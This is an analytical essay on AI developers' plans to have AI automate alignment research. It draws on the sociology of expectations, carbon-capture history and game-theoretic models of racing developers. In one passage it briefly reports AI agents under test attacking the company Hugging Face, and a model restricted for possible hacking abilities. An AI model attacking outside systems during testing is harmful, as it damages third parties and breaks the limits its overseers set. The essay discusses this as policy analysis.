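OpenAI's 2023 announcement set an ambitious goal but was vague about what would happen if the team failed. Leike and Sutskever wrote that if the team could not reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions, they hoped its findings would let OpenAI and others plan. They did not say that OpenAI would stop building more capable systems.

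In its statement from the same year, Anthropic went further, saying that if alignment proved essentially unsolvable, it would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm". If alignment proved nearly unsolvable, the response might be to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety. Anthropic also said that developers should assume they might be in one of these cases until they had sufficient evidence that they were not, but it didn't specify how much evidence would be sufficient or who would decide.

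By 2026 OpenAI was promising to slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard. In a separate policy statement, it wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". It also described there an alignment test that Astra, its flagship model, had to pass before wider use inside the company. These statements are firmer than a hope that others will plan, but OpenAI still judges for itself when a risk is unacceptable.

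A pause can reduce the risk from one model while leaving a company's overall pace of training almost unchanged. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI published these figures itself and pointed out the problem.

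### Whose claim it is

In their statements, the developers do not flatly predict that AI will solve alignment. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it announced a four-year timetable, but even then it said that it would try, was optimistic and might fail.

Some of the certainty came from media coverage of the plans. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the 2022 plan under the subheading "AI aligns itself", which left out the human reviewers. It also presented the goal in the 2023 announcement as an expectation, writing that the team "expects" to align superintelligence iteratively and solve the core technical challenges in just four years. Other summaries kept the distinction between a goal and an expectation. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview podcast, described the team as "attempting" to solve the problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating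 its own work*, put Pachocki's warning in the headline next to the news of faster research.

Simplification can also make a developer sound more cautious than it was. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause" in June, but the company had said it wanted the option of a pause.

Some researchers outside the large companies are now more confident than the developers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Neither judgement depends on future AI systems solving alignment, so the reassurance has a different basis from the promise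 that they will.

The developers still bear some responsibility for how people understand them. OpenAI opened its 2023 announcement with the four-year timetable and used a footnote to explain what would happen after a failure. In August 2026, Anthropic used a title that described automated researchers as "reliably" mitigating alignment failures but left out the qualification "well-characterized," which appears in the technical title. Readers who saw only the most prominent lines would have been more confident than the full texts justify.

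Developers themselves set the goal of having AI do most alignment research, and OpenAI has stated it publicly since 2022. The claim that this will certainly work comes mostly from other people simplifying what developers have said, though developers have sometimes encouraged this with their headlines. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI promised a plan, and in 2023 a date, but not that it guaranteed a solution.

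## How promises about a technology change what people do

A company can change what other people do by announcing a plan, even if it doesn't guarantee that the plan will work. Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how this happens with new technologies, in a field they call the sociology of expectations. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) study how people use claims about a technology's future to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty now, rather than forecasting whether the technology will succeed.

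People rely on such claims because they often have nothing better. Beckert (2016), in *Imagined Futures*, argues that investors and companies can't calculate what an uncertain future holds, so they act on shared images of it. An earlier paper of the same name (Beckert, 2011) compares these expectations to fiction. Investors treat a business plan much as readers treat a novel, going along with its events as if they were true. The plan may be honest, but it serves as a placeholder that lets people make a decision while overlooking, for the moment, what nobody can know. A donor who funds a ten-year programme on automated alignment, or a student who chooses it as a thesis topic, is in the same position as the investor.

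### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, followed expectations in a research project at the Dutch company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements. At AKZO, for example, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

Brown and Michael's study of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients, shows the steps. In interviews, they asked researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives what they had once expected from it.

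The cycle begins when people outside a project accept its promise. In the early 1990s, for example, new methods of altering animals' genes revived the idea of transplanting animal organs into people, which had fallen into disrepute. Researchers hoped to give pig organs some markers of human tissue so that a patient's immune system would tolerate them. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the technology.

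Once people accept a promise about a technology, they use it to decide which problem to solve next. In pig organ transplants, that problem was hyperacute rejection, the immune system's first, rapid attack, and many people thought everything after it would be easy. The promise also affected public bodies. A government regulator recalled that the committee overseeing the field included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone had been thinking about whole organs rather than putting animal cells into the brain.

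The agenda then attracts money and people. One researcher said a large drug company had an obvious commercial motive to invest because it saw a huge market for drugs that suppress the immune system. A leading British company expected to be running clinical trials in 1996.

At this point the promise becomes a requirement, because researchers who took the money have to deliver what they said was possible. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, call this a promise–requirement cycle, in which a vague promise brings researchers funding and a protected space for their work, but also more definite demands on them. Outsiders can face a requirement too. In a race like the one over high-definition television, a firm or government that doubts the technology may still feel it has to take part in case its rivals are right. Joly and Le Renard (2021) similarly observe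 that promises can make a new technology look like a necessity.

The promised technology doesn't always arrive. Pig organs met further immune barriers after hyperacute rejection, and by the time of the interviews many patients were hoping for stem cells instead. A kidney surgeon who had lived through the first disappointment expected stem cells to face fewer obstacles because he thought they were more natural, but a biotechnology researcher expected the same obstacles. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether the technology works, while investors, patients and public bodies usually lose out if it fails.

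### Promises that fulfil or defeat themselves

A statement about the future is performative if making it changes the future it describes. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) treat expectations as performative because they attract the interest of people whose support a technology needs. Nerlich (2017) explains that a picture of the future leads people to do things, such as investing, that bring that future closer.

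Some performative statements help to fulfil themselves. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. A promise about a technology can also help to fulfil itself if it attracts the engineers who build it. Other statements defeat themselves. A forecast that a candidate will win easily can persuade supporters to stay at home, and the candidate may lose. Likewise, a promise can defeat itself if it discourages the work needed to fulfil it.

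Many promises do neither. Beckert distinguishes his account from the theory that predictions tend to fulfil themselves. He argues that a forecast matters because it gets people to commit resources, even if it turns out to be wrong. Large investment in response to a promise is therefore poor evidence that the promise will come true.

### The certainty trough

Not everyone finds a promise equally convincing. It would be natural to expect the people closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it, but MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that the relationship is more complicated. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, and he distinguished three groups:

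- **Producers of the knowledge**, such as engineers who test the missiles, know how messy the tests are and are often quite uncertain.
- **Users of the knowledge**, such as a planner who needs a figure for a missile's accuracy, see the result without the mess and are more certain.
- **Outsiders and competitors** are uncertain again, often for economic, moral or political reasons. Barry Goldwater, a long-time sceptic of missiles, made their doubtful accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

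The certainty trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among the people closest to the work, lower among those at a middle distance, and higher again among those furthest away.

Brown and Michael argue that a scientist who needs funding becomes a user of her own results, and may make confident claims to investors while remaining doubtful in the laboratory. They add that the trough changes over time, with fewer people left in it as the problems with pig organs became widely known.

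Lahsen found a more serious difficulty when she interviewed and observed climate modellers. Producers were hard to separate from users because many groups contributed to each model, and modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the model's weaknesses. Being close to the work can make people attached to it as well as cautious about it.

The pattern only partly fits alignment. It predicts that people close to the work will be cautious, and Jakub Pachocki's public warning is consistent with that. But Adrià Garriga-Alonso was also close to the work, and he was confident enough to leave his job in AI safety. If the pattern does hold here, the people most confident in automated alignment should be those who depend on the research without doing it, such as product managers, investors and officials.

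### Carbon capture and removal

Climate policy has a long record of promised technologies that mostly arrived late or not at all. McLaren and Markusson's 2020 paper, *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, divides this history into five phases, each with its own way of stating the target and its own favoured technologies. The last column gives their view of the results at that time.

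| Form of target | Main summits | Prominent promises | Results by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise greenhouse gases | Rio, 1992 | Nuclear power | Little growth for decades |
| Percentage cuts in emissions | Kyoto, 1997 | Energy efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture | Efficiency far short of its promise; capture negligible |
| Concentration of gases in the air | Copenhagen, 2009 | Carbon capture, including on plants burning biomass | Negligible |
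| Total carbon budget | Durban, 2011; Doha, 2012 | Removing carbon from the air | Largely unproven |
| Limit on temperature | Paris, 2015 | More carbon removal; reflecting sunlight | Largely unproven |

Advocates of carbon capture and storage (CCS) promised that it would trap up to 90 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil-fuel power stations and store it underground. Research grew quickly in the early 2000s, the UN's climate science panel published a special report, and Britain set up a research consortium. Modellers then added CCS to integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy with the climate to search for the cheapest way to meet a target.

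When carbon capture and storage (CCS) was available in the models, the cheapest route was to keep coal and gas plants running for longer and fit them with capture equipment later, so emissions could fall more slowly at first. McLaren (2020), in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, explains that discounting strengthens this effect because it gives future costs less weight than present ones.

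To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a model can avoid a tonne of emissions today for $50 or remove a tonne from the air in 50 years for $300. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the later removal counts as

$300 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $26,

so waiting looks cheaper. At 1 percent it counts as about $182, and cutting emissions now looks cheaper. Neither figure allows for the chance that nobody will be able to remove the tonne when the time comes.

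Carbon capture and storage (CCS) barely got beyond research facilities. Investment fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, costs were high, and many people opposed it. But modellers had already begun combining it with bioenergy, which was easy because the models contained both. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, so burning them and storing the carbon dioxide could, in principle, leave less in the air than before. The combination, known as BECCS, was almost purely conceptual when modellers adopted it. McLaren and Markusson argue that a technology's success in the models depended less on how much it could do for the climate than on how easily modellers could represent it and how well it suited existing policy.

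Each of these technologies had entered the models as a cheaper way to reach a target. But emissions kept rising in the meantime, and modellers could eventually hardly find a route to the same target without it, partly because the world had spent years postponing the alternatives.

The promises could cause delay without anyone planning to deceive. McLaren and Markusson accept that modellers and scientists may have made them in good faith, and that the delay may have been visible only in hindsight. They also fear that the promises helped today's elites carry on as before and pass the risk to vulnerable people in the future and in poorer countries.

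### Sequence and cause

Governments delayed after each promise, but this doesn't show that the promises caused the delay. Governments had many other reasons to avoid deep emissions cuts, including the cost, voters' dislike of higher energy prices and pressure from fossil-fuel companies. They might have delayed just as long without CCS. The delay may also have led to the promises, since modellers needed new technologies to keep ambitious targets within reach after emissions failed to fall.

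McLaren and Markusson partly anticipate this objection. They describe promises, models, targets and policies as evolving together and influencing one another. They also say the changes "are not tightly correlated" and draw their national examples mainly from Britain. Lancaster University's press release, *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet*, made the stronger claim that technological promises had delayed climate action.

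The models supply the best evidence of an effect, because a modeller can remove carbon capture and storage (CCS), run the calculation again and see how much faster emissions must fall. However, this comparison covers only the models' recommendations, which governments often ignore. Capture-ready power stations are a more direct link to real decisions. Companies built new fossil-fuel plants on the understanding that they could add capture equipment later, and McLaren and Markusson write that the promise made this construction easier. But their account doesn't establish how many of those plants the companies would have built without it.

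Promises may also have done some good. As BECCS entered the models, the limits under discussion became stricter, and in 2008 Britain passed a law requiring an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050. Politicians might have rejected such targets if they had thought them unreachable. We can't tell from a history of this kind whether the stricter targets made up for slower action.

### What this means for automated alignment

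OpenAI's 2023 announcement set off the early steps of the same cycle. OpenAI committed computing power, set an agenda and a deadline, named eight people who were joining the new team, and advertised for more.

The promised tool has begun to arrive. By OpenAI's own measurements, its automated research intern already exists, whereas BECCS remained almost entirely unbuilt. But the promise also includes aligned superintelligence, and the same announcement can make that outcome less likely even as it makes the tool more likely.

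A commenter in an online discussion of the 2023 announcement wrote that people elsewhere might decide OpenAI had alignment "covered" and work on something else. The commenter added that OpenAI might also hire many of the best engineers away from places that would have tried other approaches.

An invented example shows when the worry would be justified. Suppose that 100 alignment researchers work at one company and 500 work elsewhere. After the company's announcement, 60 of the 500 join it and 40 leave the field. The company now has 160 researchers and everyone else has 400. If success requires both a capable AI researcher and outsiders who can catch its mistakes, then

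P(success) = P(capable AI researcher) × P(outsiders catch its mistakes, given that it exists).

The extra staff might raise the first probability from 40 to 50 percent, while the loss of outsiders lowers the second from 80 to 60 percent. The chance of success then falls from 32 to 30 percent, so the promise has made itself slightly less likely to come true. If the second probability falls only to 70 percent, the chance of success rises to 35 percent. In this example, the number of independent researchers who remain matters more than the 40 people who left the field.

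The discussion is evidence that people had this worry in 2023, but not that anyone left the field. Several other commenters doubted that OpenAI's plan could work, so they were unlikely to think the problem was being solved. The field grew between 2018 and 2025, but the estimates don't separate the years before and after the announcement, and the field might have grown faster without the announcement. A better test would compare job changes and grant applications before and after July 2023 with those in a similar field that received no such promise, and ask the people who left why.

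Like CCS, automated alignment may be changing from an option into a necessity. Jan Leike's 2022 proposal to have AI do alignment research was partly a fallback, but by 2026 Pachocki doubted that people would soon understand generalization well enough without more powerful AI. The change may only reflect what researchers have learned about how hard the problem is. But if developers have neglected research that doesn't need powerful AI because they expected AI to do it later, they have helped to create the need for AI.

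## The argument that frontier AI must be built first so that it can be aligned

If people need powerful AI to solve alignment, someone has to build powerful AI before anyone has solved alignment. This reasoning can justify a company in building systems that it describes as dangerous. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People working alone will not solve alignment in time.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could solve it, or do most of the research.
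3. Only those who build such an AI can use it for this purpose.
4. If careful developers hold back, others will build it anyway.
5. Therefore a careful developer should build it early.

Different people have made these claims separately, often with less confidence than the argument requires. On the first two, *OpenAI's alignment plans*, a copy of the company's 2022 strategy, says a solution that would keep working as AI improves is "likely very difficult" to find. OpenAI proposed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people. Leike went a little further in a 2023 interview about aligning AI vastly smarter than people, saying, "Maybe this problem isn't even solvable by humans who live today."

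Pachocki makes a claim similar to the third. He writes that OpenAI sought far more computing power after about 2017 because it thought this was the only way to be at the frontier of research and influence the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. For the fourth, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (Mowshowitz, 2023) quotes Leike as writing that "automated ML [machine learning] research will happen anyway".

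Developers rarely state this argument's conclusion outright. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he also says he does not think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate the research. A company can therefore have a reason to go fast even if its chief scientist would prefer everyone to go slower.

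### How much time people have

Whether people can solve alignment in time depends on when dangerous AI arrives, which developers influence. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. If people needed 20 years to solve alignment and had only five, they could try to speed up the research, delay the dangerous systems, or both. The shortage of time alone doesn't favour automating the research over delaying the systems.

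Leike's doubt about whether living people can solve the problem is a better reason for automation, because no delay would help if he is right, but he raised it only as a possibility. He also argued in 2022 that the field had more promising projects than people to do them, and that automation would let organisations turn money and computing power into alignment research. Hiring and training more people would also ease the shortage, though more slowly. The field has only several hundred people, so its progress so far is weak evidence of what a much larger one could achieve.

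### Whether the skill can be narrow

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that an AI that matched human alignment researchers would also match human researchers at making AI more capable. He is probably right, because both kinds of work involve designing experiments, writing training code and interpreting the results. He also quotes Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, asking why OpenAI didn't concentrate on the training methods, checks and tests it had listed as preparation for an automated alignment researcher.

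Leike replied that some useful systems could be much narrower. He gave the example of a theorem-proving AI that would take a formal mathematical statement and return a proof or a counterexample. An ordinary program would then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. Such a system could speed up mathematical work on alignment and find security flaws in software. Leike also argued that an AI could be very helpful with alignment research without access to the open internet.

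People have previously overestimated how general an AI must be to perform a task. A commenter in an online discussion of OpenAI's plan pointed out that in the 1970s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrongly expected superhuman chess to require general intelligence. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas alignment research draws on machine learning, mathematics, psychology and judgements about what people value. Mowshowitz agreed that a theorem prover would be useful, but he did not think it was what OpenAI meant by a human-level researcher or that it would relieve the shortage of human researchers.

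OpenAI has since preferred breadth to specialisation. Pachocki writes that the company could improve its models at mathematics research specifically, but doesn't prioritise this because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. OpenAI also expects its automated AI researcher to be able to work on safety, so it plans to use the same system for self-improvement and safety research.

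Even so, the plan could work if AI speeds up alignment research much more than capabilities research. At today's pace, for example, alignment might take another 20 years and dangerous capabilities five. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, they would take two years and six months respectively, and alignment would still come too late. For alignment to come first,

speed-up of alignment research ÷ speed-up of capabilities research > 20 ÷ 5 = 4.

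A developer can raise this ratio by building an AI that is unusually good at alignment research, though this is difficult if alignment and capabilities research require overlapping skills. The developer can also use a general AI mainly for alignment research. If capabilities research everywhere stayed at today's pace, an AI that made alignment research only five times faster would be enough, because alignment would then take four years. The outcome therefore depends as much on developers' restraint in using the AI as on its abilities.

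Capabilities research may also be easier to automate, because benchmark scores and revenue make its progress easier to measure.

Leike offered one reason to worry less, which is that faster research might not change the overall pace of progress much. Mowshowitz quotes him citing figures that show the computing power used for AI doubling about every 3.4 months, while efficiency, which depends more on research, doubled only every 16 months. Over a year, computing power would grow more than elevenfold and efficiency 1.7-fold. Leike gave this argument little weight because the trend might not continue. Automating research could itself end the trend, since efficiency would double every 1.6 months if research became ten times more productive.

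### Building a model or borrowing one

An organisation that wants to use an AI for alignment research needs access to it and enough computing power to run many copies, but doesn't necessarily have to train the AI itself. A university could rent a frontier model, and a government could pay for large-scale use. In 2023 the British government had a £100 million taskforce on frontier models, which later became the AI Security Institute. Mowshowitz urged people to consider working for the taskforce before applying to OpenAI's new team.

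Some of this work requires more than ordinary customer access. A customer can send a model questions and read its answers, but usually can't inspect its internal workings or change how the developer trains it. Scale also matters. Mowshowitz quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2023 that one approach to supervision, breaking hard tasks into easier parts, benefits a great deal from scale, so researchers outside the large companies had less reason to concentrate on it.

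A developer could give outsiders deeper access under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic has already shared some internal data with METR. Such access depends on the developer's goodwill unless a law requires it, and may come only after the developer has started using a new model internally.

Alignment researchers may need someone to build a capable AI, but not every careful organisation has to build its own. If a law guaranteed outside researchers deep access to frontier models, a safety-minded group would have much less reason to start another frontier company. The group might still want its own model if it distrusted the existing developers or expected them to act before outside researchers had finished their work.

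### A prediction that can make itself true

A developer that says "others will build it anyway" may itself affect whether they do, because its rivals are watching it too. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between building a potentially dangerous system now and waiting until people understand alignment better. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. These invented numbers include each developer's own losses if something goes wrong.

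| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 2, 7 |
| **A builds** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

If A knows that B will wait, A does best by waiting too, which gets it 10 rather than 7. If A knows that B will build, A does best by building, which gets it 4 rather than 2. The same is true for B. If each believes the other will build, both build and both predictions come true, but they get 4 each instead of the 10 each they would have had if both had waited.

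When A is unsure, its choice depends on *p*, the probability that B builds:

- Value of waiting: 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*
- Value of building: 7(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 7 − 3*p*

A does better by waiting as long as *p* is below 60 percent.

A promise that AI will solve alignment can change this calculation. If both developers believe it, building looks less dangerous whoever does it, so they might add 2 to both payoffs in every outcome where at least one builds. The value of waiting becomes 10 − 6*p* and the value of building becomes 9 − 3*p*, so A now waits only if *p* is below about 33 percent. A developer that thought its rival had a 40 percent chance of building would have waited before the promise but would build after it. If both build and the promise is false, they get 4 each.

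Financial stakes could make restraint even harder. If a lone builder expected a payoff of 12 instead of the 7 in the original table, each developer would do better by building, no matter what the other did. Trust would no longer be enough, and they would need an agreement with penalties for breaking it.

Having more developers also makes waiting riskier. If a company had five rivals, each independently 80 percent likely to wait, the chance that all five would wait would be about 33 percent. Developers can therefore reasonably believe that someone will build even if most of them are cautious. But they can change what they expect of one another by making commitments that others can verify. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can hold back at least briefly without a general agreement. Pachocki names coordinated slowing as one of the industry's main options, alongside directing automated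 research towards alignment and monitoring.

An employee may have a better excuse than the company. One online commenter compared OpenAI to a train with a lot of momentum, and said the alignment team had little influence over its speed or direction. The commenter thought a member of that team could reasonably build tools for automating alignment research, in case an accident later made the company willing to use them at scale, but still considered this a bad plan overall. Executives don't have the same excuse, because they help decide how fast the company moves.

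### The "get-out-of-jail-free card"

Soon after OpenAI announced Superalignment, another commenter in an online discussion, who dismissed the announcement as cynical public relations, wrote that the plan gave the company a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The commenter argued that OpenAI was treating alignment as something that required a large increase in capabilities, so it could claim that it had to push ahead to protect people from the systems it was building.

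The announcement doesn't establish that motive, and OpenAI committed a large amount of computing power to the project. But the charge identifies a weakness in the reasoning even if everyone at the company was sincere. If every gain in capability brings the automated alignment researcher closer, almost any capabilities project can count as safety work. Unless some result would make the company stop, the argument can justify continuing indefinitely.

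Mowshowitz quotes Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, as demanding a binding commitment that OpenAI would abandon capabilities research if it had not solved alignment within four years. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira first praised OpenAI's announcement and agreed that Miller's demand was the obvious next step. Later that month he published an opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

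Mowshowitz also wanted a commitment to halt beyond some threshold, but thought OpenAI had already strongly implied one, since a company that set up a team to align superintelligence and didn't claim success would presumably not build it. He worried that a binding deadline might tempt the company to fool itself into believing the team had succeeded. Having someone outside the company judge the team's success would be a better response to that risk than forgoing a commitment.

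### Whether the plan admits defeat

The writer Michael Dickens raises a more basic objection, that AI companies are "admitting defeat" on solving alignment themselves when they say they will use AI to do it. In his view, they think the problem may be too hard for them, yet they plan to rely on a method nobody has used for a task where failure could kill everyone. He compares them to a space agency that wants to reach the Moon before anyone has invented metalworking, and that counts switching from maple rockets to oak ones as good progress.

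Building a tool for a problem you can't solve unaided is not in itself a defeat. Astronomers needed a telescope to find Jupiter's moons. But they could first test it on distant ships and buildings, and a bad telescope did little harm. Developers can also test an AI that does research on problems with known answers, but this may reveal little about its work on problems that people can't check. Dickens also argues that a problem of unknown difficulty is harder than people think. This is a useful warning against overconfidence, but some problems turn out to be easier than expected.

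Dickens recognises that a developer could defend the plan better by saying that it has a good chance of ending in disaster, but that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence using even worse methods. He still thinks this is wrong, but he respects it more than a plan that leaves out the danger. As far as he knew, nobody directly working on building or aligning superintelligence had made this defence in that role.

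Dickens argues that developers' silence makes coordination harder. If developers play down how difficult alignment is, governments and other companies see less reason to agree on a slowdown, and without an agreement, safety-minded developers feel forced to follow a dangerous plan. In the payoff table, this would keep *p* high. Dickens wants developers to call their plans frighteningly risky while pushing for global regulation. Pachocki largely meets this demand in his essay, where he calls for international coordination and warns that no company has solved alignment well enough, although OpenAI is still pursuing the plan.

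### Trial on real systems

Defenders of the plan reply that researchers can't work out alignment entirely in advance. OpenAI said in 2022 that it would learn what works by trying to align highly capable systems. Pachocki gives two examples of alignment progress that came with progress in capabilities. Training with human feedback was key to early AI assistants, and researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing.

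These examples are good evidence that some alignment methods need new systems, but weaker evidence for building those systems quickly. A slower schedule would give researchers more time to study each model before anyone trains the next. Researchers may also learn little about superintelligence from tests on current models. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, asked how OpenAI would know if it was failing, Leike replied that one sign would be how well the alignment of GPT-5 went. Mowshowitz objected that success with GPT-5 might not carry over to a much more capable system, and that the Superalignment project existed because of this problem.

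Another reply is that a careful developer who stops may let a careless one take the lead. One online commenter, who expected OpenAI's strategy to fail, thought the company assumed that if it did not build a safe AGI, reckless open-source hackers would build one as training became cheaper. Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He argues that aligned AI could repair security flaws, stop rogue agents and help to invent new protections before other AI systems cause serious harm. But he warns that this need must not become an "excuse for recklessness", and calls racing forward at all costs absurd.

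The defence argument supports having protective systems that can keep up with likely attackers. A developer does not always need to be first to have them, and being first can be harmful if others learn from its new model how to build similar ones or are provoked into doing so. The defences also have to reach those who need them, such as hospitals and power stations, and a company does little to protect them if it uses its lead mainly to train a still more capable model.

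### Building at all, building first, or building up to a point

The argument gives some support to building capable AI. If people can't solve alignment without AI, someone will have to build an AI that can help before anyone can safely build superintelligence. But the argument doesn't establish who should build that AI or when, and people don't yet know whether they need its help.

The case for building first holds only if the developer is more careful than its rivals, spends its lead on alignment, and does not speed up its rivals too much by succeeding. Suppose a careless company is on course to build a dangerous system in 2032. A careful company builds a similar one in 2029, and the careless company, seeing that it is possible, finishes in 2030. The careful company has gained a year to use its AI for alignment, but everyone has lost two years of preparation for the careless company's system.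 The trade might still be worthwhile if automated research is very fast and trustworthy, but it is a bad one if the careful company spends 2029 racing to build its next model. Any company can also mistakenly believe that it is the careful one.

The argument best supports building AI only up to a stated level of capability. Leike proposed an AI researcher no better than the best human experts, so his argument gives no reason to go beyond that level until the AI has done the intended alignment research. Even that level may be too high. Mowshowitz thought that a human-level AI researcher would already be dangerous, and that developers might overshoot without noticing. A safer limit would depend on specific dangerous abilities and on how well people can supervise the system, and developers would have to set it before training.

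OpenAI's early statements were vague about when it would stop. *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as writing that the company would "significantly change our plans" if the balance of benefits and harms from releasing its systems shifted, but the passage doesn't specify how large a shift would be enough. Pachocki now wants governments or international bodies to turn companies' voluntary commitments into safety standards they must meet to continue development, which outside auditors could help enforce. Such standards would address both companies that fool themselves and rivals that refuse to wait. Without them, a careful developer may still have a reason to stay close to the frontier, but only a weak reason to advance it.

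## When it is reasonable to rely on better tools in the future

A developer that expects AI to do alignment research within a few years has to decide how much of that research to do now. Postponing some of it can be sensible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, chemists gain little by searching for new drugs by hand today, because the later search will find far more. The paper then describes problems that can't wait.

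### The case for waiting

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord made the general argument that early work on a distant risk is more likely to address the wrong problem, because people see distant problems less clearly than close ones. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then find that developers have built another kind. Researchers who start later know more about the system they are dealing with.

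Better tools are a second reason to wait. Suppose a study would take two years by hand, or two months with an AI researcher that arrives in 18 months. Waiting produces the result after 20 months, four months sooner, and frees people to do other things in the meantime. But if the AI researcher arrives a year late, the result takes 32 months.

The first reason has weakened since Ord wrote. Most people then thought that human-level AI was decades away, whereas OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Alignment researchers can already study systems similar to the ones they are worried about. The second reason has become stronger, because a short wait for a tool does less harm than a long one.

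### Work that is better done early

Ord's argument applied mainly to direct research on a particular danger. He thought that an early start made other work more valuable, such as deciding which problems to tackle, training people and building a field that will attract more researchers.

Work with long built-in delays also has to start early. Forethought points out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence might not speed this up much. Ajeya Cotra gave the example of stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment against a pandemic when she discussed her work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026. She recommended that people specialise now in whatever AI is likely to be worst at later.

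Routine experiments are the best alignment work to postpone. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research than conceptual research because the empirical kind resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of checking. He says people can assess conceptual research only by thinking hard about it. Training people to do this takes years, so a developer that wants such people in 2028 has to train them now. Carlsmith also expects automated experiments to improve the methods for checking conceptual research, so some of that research could wait too.

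Uncertainty about dates is another reason to start early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord that many people will be able to prepare for a late danger, but only those working today can prepare for an early one. He compared extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with extra work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. His formula multiplies three ratios:

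- how likely the early scenario is compared with the late one;
- how well people can target present work at the early scenario compared with the late one;
- how much work the late problem will receive in total compared with the early one.

A handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses, and the medians gave

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Cotton-Barratt estimated that work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the late one, even though the early scenario was much less likely. When he assumed instead that work done now attracts more work later, the result reversed, and work on the late scenario was about one and a half times as valuable. He concluded only that people might be neglecting the early scenario. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending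 more now. Ord's *Broad Timelines* has since argued that nobody can predict precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined mix of work around this uncertainty.

Early work is also worth more if danger builds up gradually. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company during the 18 months in which its systems go from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Safety knowledge gained in the first month lowers the danger in every later month, so Gan finds that a company taking computing power from customers for safety research should take relatively more at the start. In a scenario where full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51 percent. Gan assumed the initial risk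 rather than estimating it. The case for taking more at the start can also fail if safety research becomes more productive fast enough, which is what developers hope automation will achieve.

### A model of effort now and a tool later

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much present work a future tool should replace. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units. A developer can spend *e* units on safety now, which leaves the problem unsolved with probability exp(−*e*), so each unit removes about 63 percent of whatever risk remains. Later, a tool solves the problem with probability *q*, independently of the earlier work. The disaster happens only if both fail, so the expected total cost is

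*e* + 100 × (1 − *q*) × exp(−*e*).

More effort is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The two balance when 100 × (1 − *q*) × exp(−*e*) = 1, so the best effort is

*e* = ln(100 × (1 − *q*)).

The developer's effort comes to 4.6 units with no tool, 3.9 if the tool has a 50 percent chance of working, and 2.3 if it has a 90 percent chance. The remaining risk is 1 percent in all three cases. A developer that halves its effort because it expects an excellent tool can therefore leave everyone as safe as before, so cutting effort is not in itself moral hazard. But a tool with a 50 percent chance of working justifies a cut of only about 15 percent.

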